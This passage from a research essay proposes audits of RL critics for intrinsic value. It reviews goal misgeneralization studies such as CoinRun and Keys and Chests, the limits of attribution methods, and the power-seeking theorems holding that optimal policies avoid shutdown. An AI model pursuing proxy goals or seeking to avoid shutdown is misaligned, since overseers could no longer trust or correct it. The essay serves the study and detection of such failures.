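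A feature's share is its activity multiplied by how strongly the critic's estimate responds to it, so a drop in either can make the share smaller. Suppose the coin feature has an activity of 4 on an ordinary level and the estimate rises by an average of 0.5 per unit of activity, which makes its share 2. If the share is 0.5 on an altered level, the activity may have dropped to 1, or the response may have dropped to 0.125 per unit. Hilton thought both had probably happened to some extent.

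The two causes have different implications for an audit. If the activity dropped, the network had trouble detecting a coin in an unfamiliar place, and its critic might still score coins highly whenever it detects them. If the response dropped, the network detected the coin, but its critic gave the coin little weight away from the end of the level. Poor detection was probably part of the problem. The agent always appears in the center of the image, so a coin it has run past is in the left half. Hilton and colleagues noted that coins never appeared there during training, so the network never had to detect one there. But this can't explain why the agent ran past the coin in the first place, since a coin ahead of it appears in the right half as usual.

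Researchers could separate the two causes by patching the coin feature's activity at the coin's position from an ordinary game level into an altered one. If the estimate then rose by as much as the coin normally contributes, the network's only problem would be recognizing the coin.

### Comparing estimates with and without the coin

In the 2022 version of their study, Langosco and colleagues directly compared the critic's average estimates for images with and without a coin, using 950 images from different stages of levels. The coin made no discernible difference. This was much better evidence than the plot in the blog post, which covered only one run. An average can hide opposite effects on different levels, but if the critic had valued coins highly wherever they were, its average would have been clearly higher for images with a coin.

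Langosco and colleagues also made gradient maps. As in the OpenAI study, the signs were hard to interpret, so they looked only at the size of each effect. The end wall stood out on both ordinary and altered levels, while the coin, enemies and buzzsaws stood out only occasionally. The researchers tentatively concluded that the wall seemed more important than the coin, and that the coin might still matter somewhat.

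The researchers were right to be cautious, because a map without signs can't distinguish something that raises the estimate from something that lowers it. A coin and a buzzsaw may look the same. The researchers also divided each map by its largest value, which makes the maps hard to compare. If the coin's gradient is 2 and the largest gradient, at the wall, is 10, the coin appears at 0.2. If the wall's gradient is only 4 on another level, the same coin appears at 0.5, although its effect on the estimate hasn't changed. The maps therefore can't show whether the coin lost influence when it moved.

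Comparing the critic's estimates revealed more than the maps did, because it measured whether the coin's presence changes the critic's output, which is what the auditor wants to know. It also avoided the choices of baseline and features that had complicated the earlier analysis. However, a comparison tests only the change that someone thought to make, and an auditor has to suspect that the coin's position matters before thinking to move it. Attribution could help raise that suspicion, since the gradient maps highlighted the end wall even on ordinary levels, which is a good reason to try separating the wall from the coin.

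### A wall that the agent could walk through

After the 2021 experiments, the actor and the critic seemed to have learned the same proxy, since the agent ran to the end of the level and the critic's estimate rose as it got there. Langosco and colleagues tested this by letting the agent walk through the end wall. The critic's estimate peaked just before the wall, so an agent seeking the situations its critic scored highest would have stopped there. This agent went through the wall all 114 times it reached it, which makes it unlikely to stop there more than about 3 percent of the time.

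Langosco and colleagues concluded that the critic had learned to favor the wall and the actor to favor moving right. These proxies can't be told apart on ordinary levels, where moving right brings the agent to the wall and the coin next to it ends the episode. Training never included anything beyond the wall, so it never corrected either proxy there.

Further training with permeable walls would have exposed the conflict, because each step away from the wall would have lowered the critic's estimate without bringing any reward. The temporal-difference error would have been negative, at least until the critic learned that the wall was worthless, so PPO would have made the actor less likely to keep going. But the agent's weights were fixed during the test, so the actor kept moving right regardless of the critic's output.

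The agent had reached the coin by moving right, while the wall had only been near it. The actor's habit of moving right is therefore a closer parallel to collecting useless keys than the critic's preference for the wall is, because the agent kept using a means after it had stopped leading to the reward. Maps of the critic's estimate could not have revealed this habit directly, because they show which parts of an image affect the estimate, and moving right is an action, not part of the image.

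### Why the actor and critic learned different things

On ordinary levels, the actor could do well by moving right and avoiding hazards, however far away the coin was. But the critic had to estimate that distance, because the discounted reward grows as the coin gets closer. At the discount factor of 0.999 that Langosco and colleagues used, a coin 200 steps away is worth 82 percent of its full reward, and one 20 steps away is worth 98 percent. The wall is a large, reliable sign that the end of the level is near, so it is useful to the critic even though the actor hardly needs it.

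*Studying the Interplay Between the Actor and Critic Representations in Reinforcement Learning* (Garcin, McInroe et al., 2025) provides broader evidence for this explanation. Its example is an agent that inspects parts on an assembly line and accepts or rejects each one. The actor only needs to know whether to accept or reject the current part, but the critic's estimate also depends on how many parts are left, since each can bring more reward.

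The researchers then measured what information PPO agents extract from images in Procgen, a collection of games that includes the later version of CoinRun. The actor and critic specialized when they had separate networks. Compared with a shared network, the critic's features contained 35 percent more information about which training level the agent was in, and the actor's contained 20 percent less. The critic's features also contained much more information about how one moment leads to the next, while the actor's contained almost none. The researchers argue that a shared network generally can't provide the best features for both the actor and the critic.

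In the agents that Langosco and colleagues trained, the actor and critic shared the network that processed the images and had separate layers only after that, yet they still came to favor different things. Sharing a network therefore doesn't guarantee that an auditor can learn the actor's goal by examining the critic, and separate networks probably make it harder. The extra information about training levels could also mislead an audit, since a critic that recognizes particular levels may base its estimates on details unrelated to the goal.

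### How much variety prevents the failure

Koch and colleagues trained agents with the coin placed randomly in 0, 1, 2, 5 or 10 percent of levels, then tested them on levels where its position was always random. They counted a goal failure when the agent missed the coin and reached the end, and an ability failure when it died or got stuck. Randomizing the coin in just 2 percent of training levels greatly reduced goal failures. One commenter on the blog post read the chart as showing a threefold drop, but also noticed that ability failures became more common as the coin's position varied more.

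This is less variety than agents needed in the rebuilt version of Keys and Chests, where they overvalued keys unless about 10 percent of levels had surplus keys. One possible reason is that an agent that runs past the coin gets no reward on that level, while an agent that collects too many keys can still open chests. The two studies used different games and measures, so the comparison is rough.

These agents would also make a better test of attribution. The agent trained with no random coins and the one trained with 10 percent face similar tasks on ordinary levels but pursue the coin to very different degrees. If attribution can reveal what an agent values, their critics' attribution maps should differ on ordinary levels. If the maps look the same, an auditor can't rely on them without altering the levels.

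In *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), Shah, Varma and colleagues reproduced the original failure. They also found that placing the coin at random within the last 20 percent of the level during training was enough for the agent to find coins anywhere in the level. In *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor* (2024), an agent trained on ordinary levels again jumped over a coin in the middle of the level and kept heading right.

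The number of coins an agent collects can hide the failure. Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) trained a *CoinRun* agent in the usual way, and it got the coin in 59.13 percent of 50,000 altered levels, compared with 55.50 percent for a program that chose at random among moving right, jumping right and moving down to the right. A moved coin is often still in the agent's path, and the trained agent's small advantage could come from avoiding hazards. In one level, the agent kept jumping against the end wall with the coin in plain view behind it.

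Armstrong and colleagues also retrained the agent without any rewards from the altered levels. Their proprietary method, ACE, compared images from 50 such levels with the rewarded and unrewarded situations from training. It produced two candidate reward functions, one for reaching the end and one for getting the coin. A person could choose between them by looking at an example of each. The agent trained on the coin reward got the coin in 71.70 percent of levels. An agent trained on the average of the two candidates, which required no human choice, got it in 65.42 percent.

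### A critic that does check for the right tool

Later studies of CoinRun have mostly measured what agents do, but *Visualizing the World Model in an Agent's Value Function* (Naderi, Akherati and Chen, 2026) returns to comparing a critic's estimates on altered states, this time in Crafter, a simplified two-dimensional version of Minecraft. Crafter has 22 achievements, each of which gives a reward of 1 the first time the agent completes it. The agent needs an iron pickaxe to collect a diamond.

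The researchers added or removed the diamond and the pickaxe in states from the game, which gave the same four combinations as with the key and the chest. They left out states in which the agent had the materials to make a pickaxe, since a diamond would be useful there even without a pickaxe. In 95.61 percent of cases, the critic's estimate was highest when both objects were present. They ran similar tests with other objects. In 87.67 percent of cases, the estimate was highest when iron and the stone pickaxe needed to mine it were both present, and in 99.31 percent, it was higher for a ripe plant than for an unripe one.

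The ranking alone doesn't prove that the critic's estimate depends on the combination of diamond and pickaxe. A critic that added 3 points for any diamond and 2 for any pickaxe would also give its highest estimate when both were present. But Naderi and colleagues found that extra items in the inventory usually lower this critic's estimate, apparently because the agent has already collected the rewards for getting them. If a pickaxe lowers the estimate when there is no diamond and raises it when there is one, the estimate must depend on the combination.

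The difference from CoinRun probably comes from the training data. A Crafter agent can find a diamond before it has a pickaxe, or carry a pickaxe with no diamond in sight, so training penalizes a critic that ignores either one. In CoinRun training, the coin was always at the end of the level. The diamond test mostly covers combinations that the agent could encounter in training, so it doesn't show how the critic would respond to an unfamiliar obstacle, such as a diamond sealed behind an unbreakable wall.

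The Crafter agent's behavior may also match its critic's estimates more closely. In 69 percent of 10,000 episodes, the agent ended the game by walking into lava. It loses 0.1 points for each unit of health it loses, but none for dying in lava, so ending the game can be better than continuing when little reward is left. The critic's estimate was negative just before 71.84 percent of these deaths, as one would expect if the agent walked into lava when its critic rated continuing as worse than stopping. Testing this would also require knowing how often the estimate was negative when the agent stayed out of the lava.

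## How would an audit for intrinsic value be run?

An audit for intrinsic value would use attribution to find what raises a critic's value estimate, then test whether those things still raise it when they can no longer lead to reward. No published study appears to have run such an audit from start to finish. The procedure below combines parts that researchers have tried separately, so nobody yet knows how well they work together.

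Two studies come close to such an audit. Naderi and colleagues added and removed diamonds and pickaxes in Crafter, but they compared the critic's estimates only with one another, not with the returns the agent later received. *How does an agent with multiple goals choose a target*, a summary of a master's thesis at the University of Cape Town, studied an agent trained on Heist, the game that Langosco and colleagues adapted into Keys and Chests. In Heist, the agent collects up to three keys in a fixed order to open the locks in front of a gem. The author put the keys and the gem in separate arms of a maze without locks. The agent went to the blue key first 93 percent of the time, although it could have gone straight to the gem. The thesis examined the network's internal activity but not the critic's estimates.

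A full audit would have seven steps:

1. List the things the agent might value, and write down how each one leads to reward.
2. Use attribution on ordinary episodes to find features that contribute a lot to the critic's estimate.
3. Build matched levels with the thing present or absent and its route to reward open or visibly cut.
4. Compare the critic's estimates in those levels with the returns the agent gets there.
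5. Remove the feature inside the critic and check whether the excess disappears.
6. Check whether the agent will give up reward to get the thing.
7. Continue training a copy of the agent with the route cut, and see whether the value fades.

### From candidates to matched levels

A large attribution share on ordinary levels is a reason to test something, not evidence that the agent values it for itself. An example in *Counterfactual Shapley Credit Assignment* (2026), which divides the credit for success among an agent's actions, shows why. In a small maze where the agent needs a key to unlock a door, picking up the key earned no reward but got about as much credit as unlocking the door. That is correct, because the agent can't open the door without the key.

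The rest of the credit depended on the baseline. When the baseline was an agent that acts at random, nearly all 13 steps got similar credit, but when it was an agent that can only navigate, the steps after the door got almost none. An auditor should therefore try several baselines and keep anything that ranks highly under any of them. Attribution is most useful for adding candidates that nobody thought of, such as the end wall in CoinRun. A low share of the credit is not a good reason to drop a candidate already on the list.

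For each candidate, the auditor then needs many sets of four levels that differ from one another only in whether the agent has the key and whether it can reach a chest. Naderi and colleagues took one state from each episode, just before the agent first collected a diamond, which gave them 3,483 states for the diamond test. They changed only the pickaxe's entry in the inventory and the squares that contained diamonds.

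Their test also shows two ways an audit can go wrong. They replaced the diamonds with stone, which the agent can mine, so the replacement was not completely neutral. Their critic also lowers its estimate when the inventory is a sign of progress, which could hide any value it gives a single item. When they swapped inventories between early and late states of the same episode, the late inventory lowered both estimates in 89 percent of 10,000 episodes. An audit could control for this by adding a different item that signals the same progress but has no part in the route being tested.

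It also helps to cut the route in more than one way, for example by removing the chest in some levels and walling it off in others. If the estimate falls in only one of these cases, the critic may be responding to how the level looks rather than to whether the agent can still use the key.

### Measuring the excess

The auditor next runs the agent many times from each level and averages the discounted returns. *Rethinking Critic Learning in PPO* (2026) gives the formula for this measured return:

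Ĝ(s) = (G₁ + G₂ + … + G_K)/K

where each G is the return from one fresh run that starts in state s, and K is the number of runs. The excess value is V(s) − Ĝ(s). With 256 runs and a chest worth 10 that the agent opens half the time, the standard error of the average is about 0.3, which is accurate enough to detect an excess of several points. If the agent can't reach any reward at all, the return is 0 and there is no need to estimate it.

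The runs must use the agent's own policy, because the critic learned to predict that policy's returns. They must also use the same discount factor and reward as in training, including any shaping or rescaling. If the training reward came from a reward model, the auditor should separately record the return under the reward the designers intended.

The table applies this to the three critics from the earlier sections, where k is 1 if the agent has a key and c is 1 if it can reach a chest. Critic 2 appears twice, once in a world where only the chest gives reward and once in a world that gives a reward of 6 for holding the key and 4 for opening the chest.

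| Critic | Estimate, chest reachable | Estimate, chest gone | Measured return, chest gone | Excess | Estimate after more training without chests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: 10kc | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2: 6k + 4kc, key unpaid | 10 | 6 | 0 | 6 | 0 |
| 2: 6k + 4kc, key pays 6 | 10 | 6 | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| 3: 10k | 10 | 10 | 0 | 10 | 0 |

Critic 2 gives the same estimates in both worlds, but it overvalues the key by 6 points in one and makes no mistake in the other. Naderi and colleagues' comparison of estimates could not distinguish these worlds, so the audit needs measured returns.

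The excess in a single run also breaks down by step. If δ₀, δ₁ and so on are the temporal-difference errors along the run, and the episode ends in a terminal state, then

V(s₀) − G = −(δ₀ + γδ₁ + γ²δ₂ + …)

because the value estimates for all the intermediate states cancel. Suppose critic 3 watches an agent hold a useless key for three steps, after which the episode ends without reward. With a discount factor of 0.9, the errors are −1, −1 and −10, and the discounted sum is −1 − 0.9 − 8.1 = −10, which matches the excess of 10.

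This breakdown helps explain an excess. If someone has secretly emptied the chest, a critic that takes chests into account makes its error at the step where the agent finds the chest empty. Critic 3 keeps making errors until the episode ends, even when there is clearly nothing to open.

### Separating the key from general error

Critics are often wrong for reasons unrelated to any particular object. *A Closer Look at Deep Policy Gradients* (2018) found that a learned value function differed from the true one by about 50 percent. *VinePPO* (2024) ran 256 continuations from each step of a language model's reasoning and found that PPO's critic often rated hopeless situations as good and good ones as hopeless. *Rethinking Critic Learning in PPO* describes value flattening, in which a critic gives similar estimates to different states within the same response. A flattened critic's estimates would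 change little when a chest is missing, as they would for any other change to the state.

To allow for this, the auditor can subtract the excess in the same level without the key:

key-specific excess = (excess with key, chest gone) − (excess without key, chest gone)

For critic 3, the key-specific excess is 10 − 0 = 10. If a different critic estimates 8 for every level without a chest, whether or not the agent has a key, its excess is 8 in both levels and its key-specific excess is 0. That critic badly overestimates the value of levels without chests, but the key doesn't contribute to the error.

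Subtraction doesn't rule out every other explanation. *State Combinatorial Generalization In Decision Making With Conditional Diffusion Models* (2025) found that a value network gave similar estimates to familiar states and to states with new combinations of objects, which it describes as a sign of memorization. A critic that treats a key without a chest like the familiar combination of a key with a chest would produce exactly critic 3's numbers. To check how general the problem is, the auditor can cut off reward in a way that doesn't involve a useless key, such as by putting a wall between an agent without a key and all the keys. If the estimate stays high there too, the critic is unreliable on unfamiliar levels in general. If it falls there but stays high when the agent has a useless key, the auditor has better reason to think that the key has a special status.

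### Tracing the excess to a feature

The matched levels can show that the key causes the excess, but not which part of the network is responsible. To find out, the auditor can patch the feature that attribution identified, replacing its activity with its activity in the same level without the key. If the key affects critic 3's estimate only through this feature, the estimate falls from 10 to 0. As a control, the auditor can patch an unrelated feature, which should change the estimate very little.

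Removing a single feature may not lower the critic's estimate, because other features that track the same thing could keep it high. In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) found 11 channels that tracked the location of the cheese in an agent trained to find it, and concluded that the network represented its goals redundantly.

In the Heist agent, the same channels responded to all three keys and the gem, but at different strengths, so there was no separate key channel to remove. In such a network, the auditor can instead replace a whole layer's activity at the key's location. The thesis similarly set activity to zero in chosen parts of the maze, which reliably made the agent go to the remaining part. Most of the thesis's attempts to redirect the agent through single channels needed activity far outside the normal range, so they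 show what the network can be made to do, which may differ from how it normally works. Patching in activity from a matched level mostly avoids this problem.

If the actor and the critic share layers, the auditor can repeat the replacement while the agent plays. If the replacement both removes the excess and stops the agent from fetching useless keys, the excess and the fetching probably depend on the same feature.

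### What the agent will give up

The actor needs its own test, because it chooses actions without using the critic's output. The simplest test is whether the actor pursues a useless object when doing so takes no extra steps. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* placed a useless key on one of two equally short paths. The agent picked it up in 67.3 percent of runs. The researchers also ran the agent on an identical maze without the key, which is a good control because the agent might have preferred that path anyway. But picking up the key took no extra steps, so a preference for it could be much too weak to matter.

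A stronger test measures how much reward the agent will give up to fetch the key. The agent must have faced similar losses in training, because a frozen policy can't learn about new ones. In Keys and Chests, detours reduced reward so little that training gave the agent hardly any reason to avoid them. But in the mazes of Brown and Young, five extra steps lose half as much reward as the goal gives. With an agent trained with losses like these, the auditor could lengthen the detour until the agent fetches the key only half the time. The reward lost on that detour is a rough measure of how much the agent values the key.

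Even an ideal agent picks up some surplus keys, so it helps to write two reference agents by hand, one that opens chests as efficiently as possible and one that collects as many keys as possible. The auditor can then see which one the trained agent resembles as the price rises.

### Training on with the route cut

The last step is the relearning test described earlier, which shows whether the reward sustains the key's value. The auditor should run it on a copy of the agent, since the test changes the network being audited. A second copy should get the same amount of extra training on ordinary levels, to show how much the estimates drift anyway. Garcin and colleagues found that the critic influences which data the agent collects, so every run should start with the agent already holding the key.

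The amount of earlier training may also matter, as it does for rats pressing levers. *A Unified Theory of Dual-Process Control* (2022) tested this in a simulated agent. For the first 100 to 2,000 trials, depending on the run, pressing a lever earned a reward of 1 half the time. Pressing then earned nothing for 750 trials, after which the researchers measured how likely the agent still was to press. An auditor could run the same test on copies of an agent saved early and late in training, using the same learning rate for each. If the value fades more slowly in the later copies, longer training has made it harder to remove.

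### Reading the results

The table lists the main patterns and the conclusion each one supports. The last column assumes that the actor has learned to follow the critic's estimates, which the auditor has to check separately.

| Result | What it supports | Expected behavior |
|---|---|---|
| The estimate is high while the route is open and matches the measured return. It falls with the return when the cut is visible. | Legitimate instrumental value | Leaves useless keys alone |
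| There is an excess after a hidden cut but none after a visible one. | Not yet updated | Fetches keys until it finds that the chest is empty |
| There is an excess after a visible cut, but only with the key present. It fades with further training. | Blind to the cut route | Gives up reward for useless keys until further training corrects it |
| The estimate stays high after a visible cut, but so does the measured return. It does not fade. | Paid for in training | Keeps collecting keys |
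| There is an excess after a visible cut, and it is about the same without the key. | Critic error | No consistent pursuit of keys |

The first two results can come from the same critic, since a critic's inputs don't show when someone has secretly emptied a chest. The most important result for intrinsic value is an excess that remains after a visible cut and depends on the key, especially if the agent also gives something up to get the key.

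The "paid for in training" result can be misleading when the reward itself is flawed, as with the ladder in Montezuma's Revenge. The excess there could be 0, and only the second set of returns, measured with the intended reward, would show the problem.

Real results will often be mixed. A critic might have an excess of 6, of which 2 points remain without the key. Further training might lower the estimate only to 1 because the environment gives a small reward for holding keys. The auditor should then report the size of each part rather than assign the case to a single row.

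### Resources and options

A key is only useful for opening chests, so removing the chests makes it useless. Fuel, money and computing power have many uses, so removing one use may barely change their instrumental value. To produce a visible drop, the auditor has to remove every use, for example by showing the agent that the episode is about to end. Alternatively, the auditor can give the agent so much of the resource that more would be useless.

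Naderi and colleagues ran a similar test with water, which the Crafter agent needs to stay healthy. They compared the critic's estimates with and without visible water while setting the agent's health and internal water level to high or low. In 82 percent of states, visible water raised the estimate most when both were low. When health was low, it raised the estimate more at a low water level than at a high one in 98 percent of states. The critic's estimates therefore reflected the agent's need for water, though ranking the increases can't establish whether they were the right size.

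To judge the amount, the auditor needs a benchmark for how much a resource or an open option should be worth. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, provide a starting point. They define power as the ability to achieve a range of goals, and they measure it by the average optimal value of a state. For each of many reward functions R, one works out V*_R(s), the highest return that any policy could get from state s, and then averages the results. Their final measure makes two adjustments:

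POWER(s) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × E[V*_R(s) − R(s)]

E is the average over the chosen distribution of reward functions. Subtracting R(s) removes the reward for the current state, which the agent gets whatever it does next. The factor in front turns a total over all future steps into an average per step.

Suppose the reward for each state is an independent random number between 0 and 1. An agent that has been shut down stays in one state forever, so its power is 1/2, the average of one such number. An agent that can move to either of two states and stay there picks the better one, so its power is 2/3, the average of the larger of two numbers. With n such states to choose from, power is n/(n + 1). The second option adds 0.17 to power and the third adds only 0.08, so a critic that gives every extra option the same bonus will overvalue most of them.

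This calculation assumes that the agent knows the rewards before it chooses. If it had to choose first, two options would be worth no more than one, because the average reward would be 1/2 either way. An extra option adds value only if the agent will learn something about the rewards before it chooses.

For an audit, it makes sense to replace the random rewards with the tasks that the agent may really face, and to compare states with and without the resource:

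benchmark = E[V*_R(with the resource) − V*_R(without it)]

This gives the resource's value to an agent that uses it as well as possible, while the measured return gives its value to the audited agent, which may be lower. A critic's estimate above both is the clearest sign of overvaluation.

### When spare fuel is worth having

Suppose a delivery robot has finished a job and has a spare can of fuel. It will learn its next task one step from now. There is a 70 percent chance of a nearby delivery, which earns 10 and needs no extra fuel, and a 30 percent chance of a distant one, which earns 40 and requires the can. Each delivery earns its reward as soon as the robot learns the task, and the discount factor is 0.9.

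The robot's expected value is 0.9 × (0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 40) = 17.1 with the can and 0.9 × 0.7 × 10 = 6.3 without it. The can is therefore worth 10.8, more than a nearby delivery, even though the robot usually won't need it.

| What the robot knows about the next task | Value with fuel | Value without fuel | Worth of the fuel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 17.1 | 6.3 | 10.8 |
| It will be nearby | 9 | 9 | 0 |
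| It will be distant | 36 | 0 | 36 |
| There is no next task | 0 | 0 | 0 |

An auditor who looked only at episodes where the next task turned out to be nearby would measure a return of 9. The critic's correct estimate of 17.1 would then seem 8.1 too high. To avoid this mistake, the auditor has to draw the next task at random in each run.

A better test is to tell the robot what comes next, in a form it learned to read in training. A critic that values fuel only for its uses will change its estimates as shown in the table. A critic that always adds 10.8 for a can of fuel is right when the task is unknown, but it overvalues the fuel when the task is nearby or there is no task, and undervalues it when the task is distant.

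The benchmark also depends on how likely each task is. If only 5 percent of tasks are distant, the can is worth 0.9 × 0.05 × 40 = 1.8, and a critic that adds 10.8 for it overvalues it by a factor of six. The auditor should set the task probabilities before looking at the critic, preferably from records of training or planned use, and report how the result changes under other reasonable choices.

### What the power theorems leave open

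Turner and colleagues recognize the same problem in their measure. If the only reward is for being shut down, shutdown has the most power of any state. Their theorems therefore consider many ways of assigning rewards. Roughly, if one state offers copies of all of another state's options plus others, it has at least as much power as that state under most ways of reshuffling the rewards among states. They prove that for most reward functions in many environments, the best policy keeps options open and avoids shutdown.

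Thorstad's *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (2024) argues that these theorems give little support to the fear that AI systems will disempower humanity. One objection is that the theorems assume almost nothing about the designers. Designers don't choose rewards at random, so counting the possible reward functions doesn't show which ones they are likely to use. Thorstad also objects that a reason to keep options open is much weaker than a drive for permanent control over people. Money would help with many of a person's goals, but most people wouldn't rob a bank for it, because they also care about other things.

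Another objection concerns how the theorems count options. Thorstad imagines replacing the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states in which the agent can do things like count sheep but can never leave. If Dreamland is large enough, the theorems imply that most reward functions favor entering it. Turner and colleagues could reply that a sophisticated agent would see that these states are all much the same, but then they could no longer base their argument on the number of states. Or they could accept the conclusion, in which case designers could prevent agents from causing harm by giving them the option of entering Dreamland.

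The Dreamland objection matters for an audit too. In the random-reward example, replacing shutdown with ten connected states raises that option's power from 0.5 to 0.91, although nothing useful has changed. A benchmark based on actual tasks largely avoids this, because extra states add no value if no task rewards them. Thorstad's other objections matter less because the audit doesn't rely on a claim about what most AI systems will want. The benchmark measures how much an option should be worth to an agent with particular tasks, and the audit tests whether a trained critic assigns it a higher value.

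### Intermediate states and proxies

An intermediate state such as a doorway has no object to remove, so the auditor can instead start the agent just beyond the doorway, with the reward still ahead. At a discount factor of 0.9, if the last step earns 10, correct estimates might be 8.1 at the doorway, 9 one step later and 10 a step after that. It is a warning sign if the estimate peaks at the doorway and falls beyond it, or if the agent turns back to the doorway, away from the reward. The auditor can then wall up the passage beyond the doorway and measure the excess at the doorway as usual.

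A proxy may not lead to reward at all, so the auditor has to separate it from the goal instead of cutting a route to reward. Abdel Sadek and colleagues built a maze game that suits this test. A mouse gets a reward for reaching cheese, which usually sits on a dish. The auditor would place the cheese alone, the dish alone, both together or neither, and measure the excess in each case. If the dish alone raises the estimate and the return is 0, the critic is overvaluing the dish.

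For a proxy that is a place, such as the corner where the cheese usually lies, Abdel Sadek and colleagues kept the walls and the mouse's starting point fixed, moved the cheese through 122 positions, and mapped the mouse's average return for each. An auditor could map the critic's estimates in the same way and subtract the returns from them. If the critic predicts returns as though the cheese were always in the corner, its estimates will exceed the returns most for the positions where the mouse runs to the corner and misses the cheese.

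## When would such an audit mislead?

An audit can wrongly flag an agent that wants keys only to open chests, or miss one that wants keys for their own sake. Both errors can happen even if the auditor follows every step correctly, because attribution methods and critics are less reliable than in the worked examples.

### Maps that barely depend on the network

An attribution method can draw a convincing heat map over an image, called a saliency map, whatever the network has learned. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested for this on image classifiers in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. They first replaced the trained weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output down, and compared the maps before and after. In a second test, they shuffled the labels of the training images, trained a network until it had memorized nearly all of them, and compared its maps with those of a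 network trained on the correct labels. A map that reflects what a network has learned should change a lot in both tests.

Maps of plain gradients changed when the weights were random, but guided backpropagation, which discards negative gradients as it works back through the network, produced almost the same maps. Its maps looked much like the output of an edge detector, a program that outlines shapes without learning anything. After the researchers had randomized several blocks of layers, the integrated gradients map still showed the bird from the photograph, but the signs of the pixels' shares no longer matched the original map. An auditor who uses integrated gradients should therefore keep the signs, even though they are hard to interpret, because the sizes alone may mostly show the shapes in the picture.

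Failing one of these tests is a reason to suspect a method, but the tests are a poor way to choose between methods. In *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (2022), Binder, Weber and colleagues showed that maps of pure noise score very well, because two noise maps hardly ever look alike. They also found that guided backpropagation was better than several gradient methods at finding the parts of an image that change the prediction when covered. According to *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021), the results depend on the task, and guided backpropagation passes a modified version of the test.

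Huber, Limmer and André (2021), in *Benchmarking Perturbation-based Saliency Maps for Explaining Atari Agents*, applied the first test to five methods that cover or blur parts of the image, using agents that estimate the return after each action. Most of the methods passed. They then obscured the whole image, uncovered it again starting with the pixels that a map ranked highest, and tracked how quickly the agent's estimate recovered. The results depended heavily on how they obscured the image. In Pac-Man, a method that covers patches in black scored 3.08 when the hidden pixels were black, compared with 0.53 for a random map. When the hidden pixels were random noise, the same method scored 0.54, below the random map's 0.85.

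Huber and colleagues also found that the best method for explaining an agent's choice of action was not the best for explaining its estimate of the state's value. In the maps the team examined, the method that did best for actions never highlighted the game score, although the score is a good indicator of value and the other methods highlighted it regularly. Much of the newer work is about actions, so its results can't be assumed to hold for a critic. For example, Zuo, Khan and colleagues, in *Why the Agent Made that Decision*, trained a network to draw a separate map for each action. On one measure of faithfulness in Ms. Pac-Man, it scored 98.7 percent, while the weakest of five older methods scored 42.4 percent.

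### Reading a goal into a map

Even an accurate saliency map doesn't show why a region matters. In *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019) collected 46 claims that researchers had made about agents and supported with saliency maps, only three of which came with further experimental evidence. They then tested three claims of their own about agents trained with an actor-critic algorithm, using versions of Atari games in which an experimenter can move objects.

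Researchers tested the well-known claim that agents playing Breakout learn to aim the ball through a tunnel in the bricks. Saliency maps did highlight the tunnel. But when the researchers shifted the bricks sideways, the tunnel became less prominent in the maps as it moved left and more prominent as it moved right. The original map may have been accurate about that frame, but it would be a mistake to infer that the agent cares about tunnels wherever they are, much as an auditor of the CoinRun agent might have inferred that it cared about coins.

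In Amidar, a game similar to Pac-Man, the maps highlighted the displayed score. The researchers froze the score, made it count down from 3,000, reset it to zero every few steps, or replaced it with random numbers. These changes hurt the agent's performance to different degrees, but the score's prominence in the maps changed over time almost as it did in a normal game. The maps correctly showed that the score affected the agent, but not how the agent used it.

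The last claim was that enemies become more prominent as they approach the player. It had seemed true to the researchers when they watched the game. Measurements over 1,000 frames showed at best a weak relationship, and moving the enemies closer or farther away had almost no effect.

These tests are limited because a saliency map measures the effect of pixels in a single frame, while performance builds up over a whole game, so the two need not change together. The results still support Atrey and colleagues' conclusion that saliency maps are useful for exploring what an agent does but can't explain it on their own. An auditor can therefore treat each highlighted object as a hypothesis and test it by removing the object from the level.

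### What the impossibility theorems rule out

Suppose a robot has 8 units of fuel and a critic's estimate depends on that amount. Critic A adds 1.25 points per unit. Critic B adds 2 points per unit up to 6 units and subtracts 1 point for each unit after that. Both estimates are 10, and with an empty tank as the baseline, integrated gradients and Shapley values attribute 10 points to fuel for each critic. Yet a ninth unit would raise critic A's estimate to 11.25 and lower critic B's to 9. For a third critic, whose estimate rises to 4 at 4 units and falls back to 0 at 8, both methods attribute 0 points to fuel even though the estimate depends on it.

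*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves a general version of this for methods that are complete and linear, including integrated gradients and the usual Shapley methods. A complete method gives shares that add up to the difference between the output and its value at the baseline. A linear method treats each feature separately whenever the network adds up separate functions of the features. For any two ways an output might respond to small changes in a feature, there are two networks, one responding each way, for which such a method gives the feature the same share. The proof only requires the class of networks to be moderately rich, which neural networks usually are.

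The result limits any test based on such shares. Let sensitivity be the probability that the test detects a dependence on a feature when there is one, and specificity the probability that it finds none when there is none, both for the worst-case network. Then

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

If the test has a 90 percent chance of detecting a dependence, it has at most a 10 percent chance of clearing a network that has none. Answering "yes" at random 90 percent of the time, without looking at the network, would work as well.

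Worst cases might be rare in practice, so Bilodeau and colleagues also trained ten networks on each of eight datasets. They tested how well attributions predicted whether raising a feature would raise the output, and whether the output depended on the feature at all. Shapley values and integrated gradients were close to random guessing in almost every experiment. Plain gradients and two other local methods sometimes did much better on tabular data, but no method did well on images.

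The theorem covers small changes to a feature when the baseline is farther away, so it is a weaker objection to a path-removal test than it may seem. An auditor who removes a chest is testing one large change and can use the level without the chest as the baseline. The attributions of the altered pixels then add up to exactly the drop in the critic's estimate, but the auditor could get the same number by running the critic on both images and subtracting.

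Bilodeau and colleagues also recommend direct queries as the remedy. In their example, about 20,000 queries are enough to detect whether any of ten features matters, with over 90 percent sensitivity and no false alarms, provided the network's output can't change too abruptly. Testing one named object takes only two queries per level.

Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, argue that every attribution method relies on assumptions and propose a checklist for reporting them. The most important item for a critic audit is the baseline, because the choice of baseline determined whether attribution could distinguish the three example critics.

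### When the critic is simply wrong

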